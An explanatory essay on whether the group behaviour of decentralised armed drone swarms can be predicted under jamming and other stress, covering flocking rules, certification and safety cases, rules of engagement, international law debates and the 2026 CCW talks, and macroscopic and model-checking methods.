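# Predicting the Group Behaviour of Decentralised Drone Swarms under Stress, and What It Means for Certification and Rules of Engagement

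## What a decentralised drone swarm is, and what certification and rules of engagement ask of it

A decentralised drone swarm is a group of drones with no leader and no central planner. Each drone steers by its own sensors and by messages from nearby drones. Together, the drones' local reactions determine the swarm's shape, spread and direction and, if it carries weapons, the number of targets it attacks. Engineers call these collective results group behaviour, or aggregate behaviour.

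Several armed forces are working towards such swarms. Before a swarm can be used, a certification authority has to find that it meets the required standard. A commander has to issue rules of engagement, the orders on when, where, against what and with how much force a unit may act, and needs some assurance that the swarm will follow them. Both the authority and the commander have to predict how the group will behave, which they cannot look up in the software because it describes only how a single drone behaves.

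### Many drones in the air

People use the word "swarm" loosely. In *Swarm Robotics*, a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020) propose a working definition of a swarm as robots that coordinate their actions to work collectively towards a goal. Intel's light show at the 2018 Winter Olympics probably doesn't meet that definition, because an external computer commanded all 1,218 drones.

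Russia sends Shahed attack drones against Ukraine by the hundreds, and news reports routinely call the raids swarms. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026), a Ukrainian analysis, classifies them as large salvos because the drones generally follow assigned routes and there is no public evidence that they reassign targets after losses. *The Question of Swarms Control* (Verbruggen, 2019) reserves "swarm" for systems that coordinate internally and suggests "proto-swarm" for an attack by many systems that don't. A rough test is what happens when ten drones out of a hundred are shot down. In a salvo, the other ninety continue to the targets they had at launch and the lost drones' targets go untouched, while in a swarm the survivors divide those targets among themselves.

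### Four command structures

Verbruggen sorts swarms into four types by how they organise themselves, and two of the four have a central planner.

Under *centralised control*, one leader commands every drone. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli compare this to air traffic control, where all coordination passes through one centre and pilots carry out its instructions. The leader can itself be a drone, and designers can have the drone with the lowest tail number take over if the leader goes down. Under *hierarchical coordination*, orders go to several squad leaders, which pass them on to the drones in their squads. Losing one squad leader does less harm than losing a sole leader, but orders take longer to get through as the group grows.

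*Coordination by consensus* has no leader. The drones assign tasks by exchanging messages, through a vote or an auction. In a simple auction, a target appears and each drone calculates a bid from, say, its distance, its remaining battery and what it carries, then broadcasts it. The drone with the best bid takes the job. This works as long as every drone applies the same rule to the same set of bids. If a message is lost, two drones can each calculate that they have won.

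In *emergent coordination*, each drone responds to the drones around it without bargaining, and a group pattern forms. In some designs, the drones respond just by observing one another. "Decentralised swarm" covers the consensus and emergent types. Verbruggen notes that many roboticists would not call the centralised types swarms at all.

Armed forces want decentralised swarms mainly because battlefield communications are often poor and links to an operator can fail during a fight. A decentralised swarm depends less on constant contact with its operator, so it needs less bandwidth. It also has no single point of failure, so disabling one drone does not disable the others. Verbruggen adds that such swarms are easier to enlarge and can achieve complex results with simple machines.

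The price is that each drone acts on local information. A drone on the western edge has no picture of what the eastern edge has found unless the news travels across the group, and nothing guarantees that good local choices add up to a good plan. Jamshidpey, Wahby and colleagues (2025) point out that centralised behaviours are often faster and more efficient than their decentralised counterparts. Predictability suffers as well, and here the most telling witness is a physicist who had hoped for a different answer. Vásárhelyi (2026), in *Drone Swarms*, recounts how his Hungarian group flew 50 to 100 decentralised quadcopters outdoors and simulated up to 5,000, and founded a company in 2015 to sell the technology. Large-scale demand never came. The company moved into drone shows, which it runs from the centre, as do the operators of the largest swarms flying anywhere. He has a commercial stake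 in central control now, though he came to it by way of the alternative. His comparison, in short:

| | Central control | Decentralised control |
|---|---|---|
| Where decisions happen | Ground station or central planner | On board each drone |
| What the operator specifies | What to do and how | What to do; the drones work out how |
| Predictability | High, in both space and time | Lower; the same mission can unfold differently |
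| Links it depends on | A reliable link to the centre | Mostly links between neighbours |
| Typical failure | Loss of the centre can stop everything | Gradual decline as drones drop out |
| Response to local change | Slow, since the centre must replan | Fast |
| Testing and certification | Easier | Difficult |

Vásárhelyi argues that decentralisation is only partly responsible for robustness, because engineers can build redundancy into a centralised system too. He expects most practical systems to end up as hybrids that decentralise only where the benefit is clear, as in last-second collision avoidance.

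### Three rules and a flock

The standard example of emergent coordination comes from computer animation. Reynolds (1987), in *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, wanted to animate a flock of birds without scripting the path of every bird. He programmed one simulated bird, made many copies and let them interact. Each copy followed three rules, with the earlier rule taking precedence:

1. Avoid collisions with nearby flockmates.
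2. Match the velocity (heading and speed) of nearby flockmates.
3. Stay close to nearby flockmates.

"Nearby" matters a great deal here, since no bird in the simulation responds to the flock as a whole.

A row of four drones is enough to show the mechanism. Drones A, B, C and D, ordered from west to east, fly north, and each receives messages only from the drones directly beside it. A meets a mast, turns 30 degrees to the west and holds that heading. Suppose that, for the second rule, each of the others repeatedly resets its heading to the average of its own and its neighbours' headings. After one update, B has turned 10 degrees, the average of 30, 0 and 0, while C and D still fly straight. After two, B has turned about 13 degrees and C about 3. D starts to turn only at the third update, by less than 2 degrees, and needs about thirty updates to come within 3 degrees of A's heading. Meanwhile,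 the gap between A and B has widened, so the third rule draws B westward, then C, then D, and the first rule keeps them from getting too close to each other.

The whole row has swung west. D never received a message from A and has no data about the mast, and the code contains no instruction for the row to turn. This is emergent behaviour, which is group behaviour that arises from interactions between drones and their surroundings and that nobody programmed into any one drone.

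Suppose the drones run the same code, but a jammer cuts the link between B and C before A turns. B averages its heading with A's alone and turns west, while C and D have only each other to match and continue north. The swarm is now two groups that cannot communicate, which engineers call a partition. An inspector who took the four drones apart afterwards would find no fault in any of them.

Reynolds ran into a mild form of this. He enjoyed the surprises at first, but less as deadlines approached, and he spent a lot of time trying to get flocks to move as intended. Small changes in the settings matter too. *Flocking phase transition and threat responses in bio-inspired autonomous drone swarms* (2025) reports that minimal local rules are enough to produce several distinct collective patterns, and that adjusting the strength of the rules is an efficient way to tune a swarm's stability and flexibility.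 This helps designers, but it also means that someone who reads the rules without the settings learns rather little about what the group will do.

According to Verbruggen, engineers get the group behaviour they want largely by trial and error. They change the algorithm a little, run it, look at the result and change it again. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli found no general method that explains how individual rules relate to group behaviour. Both studies are several years old, and whether models have since closed that gap is disputed.

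Operators cannot give an order to a swarm as a whole, because only the individual drones can receive one. Verbruggen lists four ways to steer a swarm. An operator can switch the drones between pre-programmed behaviours, change a parameter such as the minimum spacing, take over one drone and let the others respond to it, or place virtual markers in the environment that attract or repel the drones. In all four, the drones determine the details of their own movement. When the US Air Force began testing Perdix, a swarm of 103 very small drones released from a military aircraft, planners asked for a flight plan for each drone. No such plans existed, because the drones set their own paths in flight. According to Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, the planners had to get used to asking for a box of airspace instead.

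### Safe to fly, and cleared to use force

Requiring a swarm to stay in a box is reasonable only if someone can show that it will. Engineers do this through *verification* and *validation*. Verification, as NASA explains it, gives objective evidence that a system meets every "shall" statement in its requirements. Validation shows that the system does what its users expect in its intended environment. For example, measuring the gaps between drones in flight would verify the requirement that each drone shall keep ten metres from its neighbours. Validation would show whether drones that keep this distance will actually search a valley in gusting wind.

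Verbruggen writes that it is possible to verify and validate a single drone, but that nobody can verify or validate a swarm from the programming of its individual drones. She adds that verifying and validating the swarm by other means is not fundamentally impossible, and that researchers are working on it.

Most of the trouble comes from the environment. *Stress* means conditions outside calm operation: jamming, loss of satellite positioning, lost drones, faults, delayed messages or hostile interference. Some of these affect one drone at a time, and a swarm copes well with those. If each of fifty drones has an independent 2 per cent chance of failing on a mission, the chance of losing ten or more is about one in twenty million. That calculation doesn't apply to a *common-cause failure*, in which a jammer or a shared software fault can disable ten drones, or all fifty, in the same second.

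*Certification* is an authority's formal finding that a system meets the standard required for use. In British defence, the evidence for this finding is presented as a *safety case*, which the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) defines as a structured argument, backed by a body of evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". The claim is limited to that application and environment, so a case built on twenty drones over an empty sea range with clear radio links does not cover two hundred drones operating under radio jamming over a town.

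A certificate of this kind covers flight safety. *MASSC Issue 3*, a British manual on safety cases for air systems, applies the method to military-registered aircraft. For a swarm, typical hazards would be collisions, drones straying out of their airspace and wreckage falling on people. Permission to attack comes through a separate process. International law requires states that are studying or developing a new weapon, means or method of warfare to examine whether their forces can use it lawfully. This *weapons review* is often called an Article 36 review, after a clause in a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions.

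Rules of engagement come after certification and belong to a particular operation. The US Army's *Operational Law Handbook 2020* (2020) repeats the US military's definition of them as directives from a competent military authority that set out the circumstances and limitations under which US forces will start or continue combat. The standing US rules are secret, so outside researchers who test a swarm against "rules of engagement" are using rules they devised themselves.

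A swarm can pass one of these checks and fail another. For example, an unarmed survey swarm may have a sound safety case but no authority to attack, while an armed swarm may carry a lawful warhead but be too prone to collisions to share airspace with crewed aircraft.

Both kinds of approval still need a claim about what the group will do. This is fairly clear for flight safety, since collisions happen between drones and the swarm stays inside its assigned airspace only if every drone does. For rules of engagement, it depends on the rule. A drone can check a ban on attacks east of a river against its own position, as long as it knows that position. A cap of two strikes for the whole swarm is a *collective limit*, a rule about the swarm's total conduct. No drone can check it alone, because each needs to know how many strikes the others have made. If the swarm splits and each half keeps its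 own count, each half can make two strikes without its count exceeding the cap, for a total of four. A commander who sets such a cap is therefore relying on a forecast of how well the swarm will stay connected, and so is a reviewer who counts the cap as a reason to find the weapon lawful.

### What is flying in 2026

Small groups of drones can now coordinate, but claims about large autonomous swarms in combat are still mostly unproven. Militarnyi describes Ukrainian systems that divide up roles and react to losses, in groups of three, eight or at most about twenty-five. Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, credit software from the company Swarmer with supporting more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024, with a human confirming the target. They help to develop such software, and the figure doesn't show how many of those missions involved drones coordinating with one another.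 RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* describes current technology as one operator directing many machines. Aviation Week's *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials* covers flight trials of the SwarmMaster system, which also fits that description. In the United States, Stassis (2026), in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*, reports that software from Shield AI flew uncrewed combat aircraft in formation for the first time. Chinese state television showed a system called Atlas launching drones in March, but Liang (2026), in *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors*, quotes a state electronics group's caution that hundreds of drones flying together may look impressive without being effective in combat. Bates and Quick (2025), in *Drones Aren’t Swarming Yet*, are the most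 critical, reporting that after at least a hundred interviews they had seen no true swarming anywhere. Their definition is strict, and Bates's company sells the kind of software they think is missing.

### Four views

The dispute is largely about machines that armed forces do not yet field in large numbers, and there are four main views. The first is that nobody can predict the group behaviour of such swarms under stress well enough, so no authority should certify them to use force. The second is that prediction can be good enough for stated conditions if engineers combine simulation and flight tests with macroscopic models, which track how many drones are in each state, not what each one does. The third is to rely less on prediction and more on limits built into every drone, enforced by run-time assurance (an on-board monitor that overrides the main controller when the drone is about to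 break a safety limit). The fourth is that states already have the tools they need in weapons reviews and the responsibility of the commander who chooses to launch.

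## The view that such swarms cannot be certified to use force

No single author makes the whole case against certifying armed decentralised swarms. Verbruggen supplies most of the engineering, and lawyers and campaigners supply most of the law. An early warning came from a campaign group called Article 36, which takes its name from the treaty clause on weapons reviews. Article 36's *Swarms* (2019) describes fears that practically unlimited numbers of armed mini-drones could become "scalable weapons of mass destruction". Put together, the argument has five premises:

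1. Checking every drone does not check the group.
2. Once a swarm is flying, operators can steer it only indirectly.
3. They may be unable to stop it if it misbehaves.
4. Its behaviour is even harder to foresee when it meets an opposing swarm.
5. The law requires anyone who uses a weapon to foresee and limit its effects.

If all five hold, nobody can lawfully attack with such a swarm, and no authority should certify one for that purpose.

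### Checking the drones and checking the swarm

The jammed row of four drones split in two although none of them was faulty. Verbruggen adds that even the checks on single drones are often weak. Programmers write much swarm code ad hoc and seldom use formal methods, which prove mathematically that a program meets its specification. Engineers have also tried to prove properties of the whole swarm with classical control models, but these often fail in practice because real drones don't update in step and nobody has complete information about the state of the swarm. Programmers also add some randomness so that the drones don't all take the same action at once.

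Exhaustive testing is infeasible. Suppose each of fifty drones can be in one of five modes: searching, approaching, attacking, returning or idle. The swarm then has about 9 × 10³⁴ possible combinations of modes, even without counting differences in position or wind. A computer that checked a billion combinations per second would need almost three billion billion years. Engineers call this problem state space explosion, and Verbruggen notes that it also makes errors hard to find and recreate.

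The number is a weaker objection than it looks. If the drones are interchangeable and the question is only how many are attacking, an engineer can just count the drones in each mode. That leaves 316,251 possible sets of counts, which a laptop can go through in moments. But this method doesn't track individual drones, so it can't be used to check whether a particular drone has crossed a river.

### Hard to predict, or impossible?

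Verbruggen rules out only verification based on the individual drones' programming. A primer from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, leaves out this qualification and treats the limits of one method as a fact about all swarms. It says that "the collective behaviour of swarms cannot be validated and verified" and that using a swarm may therefore violate international law. Yet the primer ends by recommending more research before anyone uses swarms on the battlefield, which would make little sense if the problem had no solution.

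The word "emergence" adds to the confusion. Some definitions make unpredictability part of its meaning, so that calling a swarm emergent settles the matter before anyone has run a test. Jochen Fromm's classification from 2005 is more useful here because it separates four types:

- **Type I:** the parts produce a whole that doesn't act back on them, as in a clock. This is predictable.
- **Type II:** the whole also influences the parts, as when a flock's movement changes each bird's course. This is predictable in principle.
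- **Type III:** many feedback loops operate at once, some amplifying changes and others damping them, as in a stock market. This is not predictable.
- **Type IV:** an entirely new level of organisation appears, such as life or culture. This is not predictable even in principle.

Fromm puts swarms in Type II, so under his scheme an engineer who knows the rules, settings and surroundings could in principle predict what the group will do.

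Hälterlein (2025) is more pessimistic, arguing in *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming* that a robot swarm modelled on nature inherits the risks of natural swarms along with their strengths. He relies on complexity science, which treats swarms as systems that learn from experience and keep adapting. That description suits a swarm of drones that continue to learn in flight, which might belong in Type III, but it is less convincing for drones that follow three fixed rules, as Reynolds's simulated birds did.

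Fromm's label, "predictable in principle", gives a certification authority little assurance, though. It may be fairly easy to forecast whether a group will hold together at all, but the details are much harder. Forecasts are least reliable near the settings at which a swarm switches from one pattern to another, and jamming can push it across such a boundary by changing which drones receive one another's signals. The label also describes a class of systems, so an authority can't use it to judge how far off the forecast for a particular swarm will be.

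The strongest version of this view is that armed decentralised swarms cannot be certified until someone produces adequate evidence for the conditions in which they would fight. It doesn't depend on certification being impossible, because applicants have to show that their system meets the standard, and an authority can refuse a certificate without proving that nobody ever could. Verbruggen's description of the evidence in 2019 supports this version. Most tests took place in simulations or laboratories, and the few outdoor demonstrations assumed good communications and either simplified the surroundings or used a smaller swarm. However, better tests could refute this version, and it doesn't rule out a certificate for narrow conditions.

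### Steering and stopping a swarm in flight

All four ways of steering a swarm work through the drones' reactions, so operators have to know what the swarm is doing and how it will respond. Verbruggen reports that operators struggle with both. The visible shape of the swarm doesn't always show how well it is performing. When drones coordinate by consensus, people can't easily see an agreement forming. Each additional drone makes the group harder to follow, and frequent updates from all of them would take a lot of bandwidth.

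Pre-programmed tactics make the operator's job easier. The US Naval Postgraduate School has been developing "playbooks" from which an operator picks a group behaviour, and Verbruggen expects this to be the most common method in battle. She objects that a playbook reflects what its designers intended, which may not be what the operator needs at the time. She describes a similar contrast between two American air-defence systems. Commanders on Aegis ships write a specific doctrine for each mission, whereas Patriot operators choose between preset modes.

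Preset modes alone can't be a bar to approval, since Patriot has them and has been in service for decades. A lack of control after launch can't be one either, since nobody can steer an artillery shell. Verbruggen argues that swarms, unlike munitions, need some control after launch, because far more can happen once they are in the air and the drones respond to one another. That is reasonable, but it means indirect steering is mainly a problem when prediction is poor. An operator who could forecast the response to each command would have little reason to mind that the command worked indirectly. Verbruggen suggests software that simulates a command's effect before the operator sends it.

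There is little evidence that operators may be unable to abort a mission. Verbruggen reports that some researchers think it might be difficult to call off a swarm that acts dangerously or unexpectedly, but she cites a 2013 review of swarm robotics and describes no trial in which an abort failed. Stopping a swarm is also simpler than steering it, because the drones don't have to coordinate. Each drone can carry a timer that ends its attack even if it receives no message. A radio order is less reliable because it may reach only some of the drones if the swarm's network has split. Even after a successful abort, drones that come down with live warheads can kill civilians later. Verbruggen raises this danger for drones that the enemy shoots down.

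### When two swarms meet

Verbruggen writes that the problems of control get worse when one emergent swarm meets another. An example with invented numbers shows why. A patrol swarm keeps at least 200 metres from any unidentified aircraft, while an opposing swarm approaches unidentified aircraft to within 100 metres to inspect them. Each behaves well in its own trials. When they meet, the first retreats and the second follows, and at 15 metres per second they travel nine kilometres in ten minutes. If a border lies five kilometres away in that direction, both cross it, although no one ordered an incursion and no drone malfunctioned.

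A country may mistake a swarm that strays into its airspace for an attack. Verbruggen points out that an adversary probably can't tell whether an approaching swarm is armed, and that even an unarmed one could escalate a conflict by straying across a border.

A developer can fly two of its own swarms against each other, but it can't test against the enemy's swarm, because the enemy keeps its software secret and can change it the night before a battle. The argument against certification therefore doesn't depend on the broader claim, made in some versions, that no one has ever tested two opposing swarms together. Authorities accept a similar gap when they approve missiles without testing them against every possible decoy. But a missile that follows a decoy usually just misses, while a swarm that reacts to another swarm keeps flying and may then choose targets in a situation its designers never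 tested.

### What the law asks a user to foresee

The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions treats an attack as indiscriminate if it uses a weapon whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the protocol requires. Governments have discussed how this applies to autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts particular types of weapon. The December 2025 *Rolling text* from their group of experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) included a provisional ban on using such systems "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited", as humanitarian law requires "in the circumstances of their use".

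Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, argues that autonomous weapons already fail this kind of test. He writes that the law requires people to fully predict a weapon's choices, which they can't do if the weapon uses machine learning. He adds that the law treats each attack as the result of one decision, whereas drone swarms are decentralised by definition. Both claims go too far. The legal provision he cites doesn't require full prediction, only that attackers take feasible precautions and refrain from attacks that they may expect to cause excessive civilian harm. Swarms also aren't decentralised by definition, since two of Verbruggen's four types have a central planner.

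The law concerns the effects of an attack, and a commander can sometimes foresee those without knowing what each drone will do. Suppose forty drones attack a group of warships a hundred kilometres from the nearest civilian vessel. The commander doesn't know which drone will hit which ship, or how many hits each ship will take, but every likely outcome is damage to a warship. Over a town, the same uncertainty could mean the commander doesn't know whether a drone will hit a radar or the clinic next to it. The commander needs a reliable limit on what the swarm might do, and confidence that everything within that limit is lawful.

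The attack at sea is lawful only if the drones stay in the area, and an enemy who falsifies their satellite positioning could send all forty towards a shipping lane. Castellanos-Jankiewicz notes that after a jammed mission it can also be impossible to establish what the drones saw or targeted, which leaves engineers with little evidence for correcting their forecasts.

Verbruggen raises a related problem. Lawyers normally assess an attack before launch, and the operator of a drone or aircraft checks again before the final engagement whether the situation has changed. Swarm operators may be unable to make this second check well because the drones carry simple sensors and the link is slow. If the swarm also decides how to carry out the mission, nobody can guarantee that its method will be lawful.

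One legal objection would apply even to a perfectly predictable swarm. At a workshop described by SIPRI (2023), the Stockholm peace research institute, participants broadly agreed that the law permits only limited reliance on autonomous weapons. One of their reasons was that some rules require judgements about context that no one can translate into technical indicators. SIPRI adds that people still disagree about where the limits lie.

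### Bans and limits

Few of the people who make these arguments ask for a ban on all armed swarms. Verbruggen wants diplomats to discuss swarms specifically and defence programmes to pay for research on human control, verification and realistic test sites. The Lowy Institute's primer recommends proper weapons reviews. Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants a binding treaty with enforceable duties for states that field unpredictable weapons and liability for the companies that build them.

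The International Committee of the Red Cross has called for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons. The ban would cover a swarm only if the swarm is unpredictable, which is disputed. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) also proposes two stricter rules. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people, and the other would restrict the rest to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. Such objects stay military, whereas a bus that carries soldiers in the morning may be an ordinary civilian bus by the time a weapon strikes it. A sufficiently predictable swarm could still attack warships under these rules.

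Other proposals accept some unpredictability and try to contain it. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, by Boulanin, Peldán Carlsson and colleagues, proposes controls on the weapon's parameters (such as the types of target), controls on the environment in which forces use it, and human supervision. Under the experts' December text, states should similarly limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. Supporting such limits means accepting that a weapon can be somewhat unpredictable and still lawful.

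The *Statement on Box V* (2026) from Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign coalition, treats users' functional understanding of a weapon as a key component of meaningful human control. This standard is hard for a swarm to meet because its operator may know every rule that a single drone follows and still be unable to predict what fifty will do together.

### The Geneva talks in November 2026

UN General Assembly resolution 80/57 reaffirms that nobody may use a weapon, autonomous or otherwise, that cannot comply with humanitarian law. States accept this principle but disagree about whether autonomous weapons need new rules.

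The CCW's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the experts have 2027 and 2028 to draw up an international instrument, and states will decide afterwards whether it is to be legally binding. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", so states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

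Russia maintains that existing law already covers these weapons. At a preparatory meeting in September, its delegate saw no convincing argument for further restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own forms of human control, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol, and Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to one. Britain and China took neither side in September and asked for a mandate that could win broad support. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided over the conference, called the conference's result a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

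The December 2025 draft requires users to anticipate effects but does not contain the word "predictable". *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) records that participants at a January consultation noticed that earlier agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability was missing. Predictability returned in the July draft, which, according to the ICRC's paper, required testing in realistic and variable environments and required the functions for identifying, selecting and engaging targets to be "adequately predictable and reliable". That draft would have obliged states to test under something like stress, though "adequately" leaves the threshold open. The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September, but Austria complained that important paragraphs had been deleted at the last minute. It didn't specify which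 ones, so the July wording may not be what states finally accepted.

Swarms have received much less attention. Verbruggen found in 2019 that diplomats had mentioned them only in passing, and in 2020 UNIDIR published *The Advent of Robotic Swarms Will Further Complicate Multilateral Negotiations*. The December 2025 text does not use the word "swarm", but its definition probably covers them. An earlier draft referred to "an integrated combination", which Article 36 (2025) warned could imply a single physical unit. The December version refers to "a functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons", which fits a swarm better.

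The proposal still doesn't settle whether a swarm is one weapon system or many, and its limit on engagements depends on the answer. Suppose a state sets the limit at two engagements per system. If fifty drones count as one system, the whole swarm may attack twice, and the drones have to keep a shared count, which can fail if groups of them lose radio contact with each other. If each drone is a separate system, it can check its own limit without a radio link, but the swarm may attack a hundred times.

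## The view that group behaviour can be predicted with models and layered evidence

Swarm engineers mostly concede that nobody can predict where each drone will be in ten minutes, but they think this matters less than it seems to because commanders need to know what the group will do. A commander who sends sixty drones to search a valley wants to know how much of it they will cover, how many will come back and how many might attack. Lerman, Martinoli and Galstyan, in *A Review of Probabilistic Macroscopic Models for Swarm Robotic Systems*, say that each robot behaves partly at random but that the collective behaviour of swarms is "statistically predictable".

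Supporters of this view compare a swarm to a gas. Nobody can follow one molecule of air around a room, but the air pressure is easy to predict because it averages over an enormous number of molecules. The comparison needs some defending, because sixty is a small number to average over and drones are designed to react to one another.

Winfield, Swana and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the ethical governance of swarm robotic systems in the real world* that emergent properties, which are bugs in most machines, are what swarm designers want. They think engineers can make swarms safe and dependable as long as someone assesses the risks of the whole swarm as well as those of each robot. They could therefore accept the first premise of the case against certification, that checking every drone does not check the group, and reply that engineers should check the group too. Almost all of this work concerns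 civil robots, many of them in laboratories, so applying it to armed drones is an extrapolation.

### From one drone to sixty

A macroscopic model starts from a state machine, which is a diagram of a single robot's program. Each box is an activity, such as searching, avoiding a collision or returning home. Each arrow is a switch from one activity to another, with a probability per time step.

Lerman and colleagues keep the diagram, but each box now holds the number of robots in that state, such as the number that are searching. Each box has a *rate equation*, which describes how the average number of robots in it changes over time. Each arrow becomes a term that is added in the equation for the box it points to and subtracted in the equation for the box it leaves.

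Suppose sixty drones are searching a valley. At each step, a searching drone has a probability of 0.1 of coming too close to another drone and starting to avoid it. Avoiding takes five steps on average, so about a fifth of the avoiding drones go back to searching at each step. If S is the number searching and A the number avoiding, then:

change in A per step = 0.1 × S − A/5

The change in S is the same with the signs reversed, since no drones leave the swarm. If all sixty start out searching, on average 6 are avoiding after one step, 10.2 after two and 19.4 after ten. The averages settle when as many drones start avoiding as stop, which happens when 0.1 × S equals A/5, or A = 0.5 × S. A third of the swarm is then avoiding, which means forty drones are searching and twenty are avoiding, and about four switch in each direction at every step.

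If the same swarm flies in a narrower valley, crowding doubles the probability to 0.2. The balance becomes A = S, so half the swarm is avoiding and thirty drones are searching instead of forty. If each searcher covers ground at the same speed as before, the search takes a third longer. The share of drones avoiding, a third before and half now, isn't written into any drone's program, but anyone with the two rates can work it out on paper.

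Designers can also use such models to decide how many robots to use. Lerman and Galstyan modelled robots that collect objects and carry them to a common home area, where they get in each other's way. Adding robots speeds up the work until the swarm reaches its best size, and adding more slows it down. That best size is smaller when each robot spends longer avoiding the others. The model's predictions agreed well with simulations of one to twenty robots.

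Another classic case deals with cooperation. Robots have to pull sticks out of the ground, and each stick needs two robots. One robot grips a stick and waits for a second, but gives up after a while. Correll and Hamann (2015), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Swarming Systems*, derive the best average waiting time for a simplified version:

best waiting time = 1 / ((sticks − robots) × p)

Here p is the rate at which a searching robot comes across any one site. The formula applies only if there are more sticks than robots. Otherwise, waiting longer always helps. With ten sites, eight robots and p = 0.05, the best wait is 10 time units. A designer can calculate in advance that if the swarm loses four robots, the best wait drops to about 3.3, so the survivors will wait three times as long as they should unless they adjust. The same reasoning could apply to drones that have to wait for a second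 drone to confirm a target.

### What an average leaves out

Lerman and colleagues warn that a rate equation does not reproduce the result of a single experiment. It gives the average over many, and one mission can stray from that average. In the valley example, if the drones behave independently, the number avoiding will be between 13 and 27 about nineteen times out of twenty. With 6,000 drones, the range is roughly 1,927 to 2,073, which is far narrower in proportion. Contrary to what people tend to expect, large swarms are easier to predict in this respect.

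Averages predict a swarm's behaviour well only when its drones fail independently, not when they fail from a common cause. If a jammer has an even chance of sending all sixty drones home or none, the average is thirty, but no mission has that result. Adding drones doesn't make the average a better prediction. Winfield and colleagues' claim that a decentralised swarm has no common-mode failure point is true only of its command structure.

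Averages can also be the wrong thing to forecast. Suppose a model predicts that, at a given moment, 2 per cent of a fifty-drone swarm will be on the wrong side of a river, which is one drone on average. If the drones stray independently, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one is across, and one is enough to break a rule against crossing. Rules of engagement often concern the worst drone or the worst minute. A model can address these cases, but it has to include the spread of outcomes as well as the mean.

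The basic equations don't account for rivers, because they assume that the robots are well mixed, so every searching drone has the same chance of meeting another wherever it is. Lerman and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fails when robots bunch together, as they do in crowded spaces. Correll and Hamann describe spatial models that drop it. These models track the density of the swarm at each point, with one term for deliberate movement and another for random movement, and so give the expected share of the swarm in any area at any time. However, the equation is harder and has more quantities to measure.

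The basic model also has no memory. In the valley, a fifth of the avoiding drones stop avoiding at each step, regardless of how long they have been doing so. If every manoeuvre instead takes exactly five steps, the share avoiding still settles at a third, but the number avoiding first climbs to nearly 25 at the fifth step, a surge that an engineer would miss by looking only at the long-run figure.

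Engineers estimate the models' rates from geometry, measure them with one or two robots, or choose the values that best fit the data. They usually do this in calm conditions, but jamming or damage can change the rates. Lerman and colleagues add that some quantities are harder to predict than others. Models do well at predicting results such as how many sticks the robots pull out, but they may need fitting to data to predict how many robots are searching or avoiding, which is the kind of quantity in the worked example above.

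Correll and Hamann point out that models with different dynamics can match the same experimental data. For instance, cockroaches may gather because large groups attract newcomers or because cockroaches in large groups stay longer. A model can therefore fit calm trials very well but have the wrong mechanism, and then there is little reason to trust its predictions under stress.

Some engineers would deal with this by looking for the conditions in which the swarm breaks down. Hildmann, Nockerts and colleagues, in *How the engineering of Swarming Behaviors could be drawing on Social Sciences*, recommend varying the swarm's density, radio range and noise level to find the tipping points where a small change produces a different group behaviour. Reducing the radio range, for example, will probably make performance decline steadily until the swarm suddenly breaks down. They also want engineers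 to test swarms in scenarios where they will fail. An authority could then certify a swarm for conditions well away from the tipping points, much as it certifies an aircraft for a range of speeds above the stall. This would answer the objection that forecasts are least reliable near tipping points, but only where the operator can tell how close the swarm is to one, which is harder in combat because the enemy can affect the radio range.

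### Checking every run

Simulation shows only what happened in the runs that someone tried. *Model checking* determines whether the system could break a given rule in any possible run, however unlikely. An engineer supplies a finite-state model and writes the rule in a formal notation that can express "always" and "eventually". Software then explores every state the model can reach. If it finds a violation, it returns a *counterexample*, the sequence of states that leads to the violation. *Probabilistic* model checking also calculates how likely a violation is across all runs.

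In *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024) describe five robots that fetch coats in a mock cloakroom, wandering at random until they find something to carry. One rule bars robots from the area in front of the fire exit. The checker returned a counterexample in which a robot enters that area at step 11, about eleven seconds into the run. A designer can trace those steps to see what went wrong, which is far more useful than knowing only that the swarm sometimes fails.

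If every robot has its own state machine, the number of combined states soon becomes too large to check, a problem called state space explosion. In *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Behaviours*, Konur, Dixon and Fisher used the model checker PRISM, which could then handle models with about ten billion states. Fifteen robots with five activities each exceed that limit. Konur and colleagues therefore used a single state machine that counts the robots in each activity. Even five hundred robots then have only about 2.7 billion possible sets of counts.

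They applied this to robots that search for food, carry it to a nest and rest. In one version, with 100 to 200 robots, PRISM calculated a probability of 0.99 that the number searching would never fall below ten after the first 2,000 seconds. A military user might want the same kind of guarantee about the number of drones watching a road, or a ceiling on the number attacking, although a one-in-a-hundred chance of failure would be far too high for most safety purposes. Checking every run of the model also does not cover everything a real swarm might do, because the model left out collision avoidance and had too little random variation. At each step, it moved the average number of robots between activities, rounded to whole robots.

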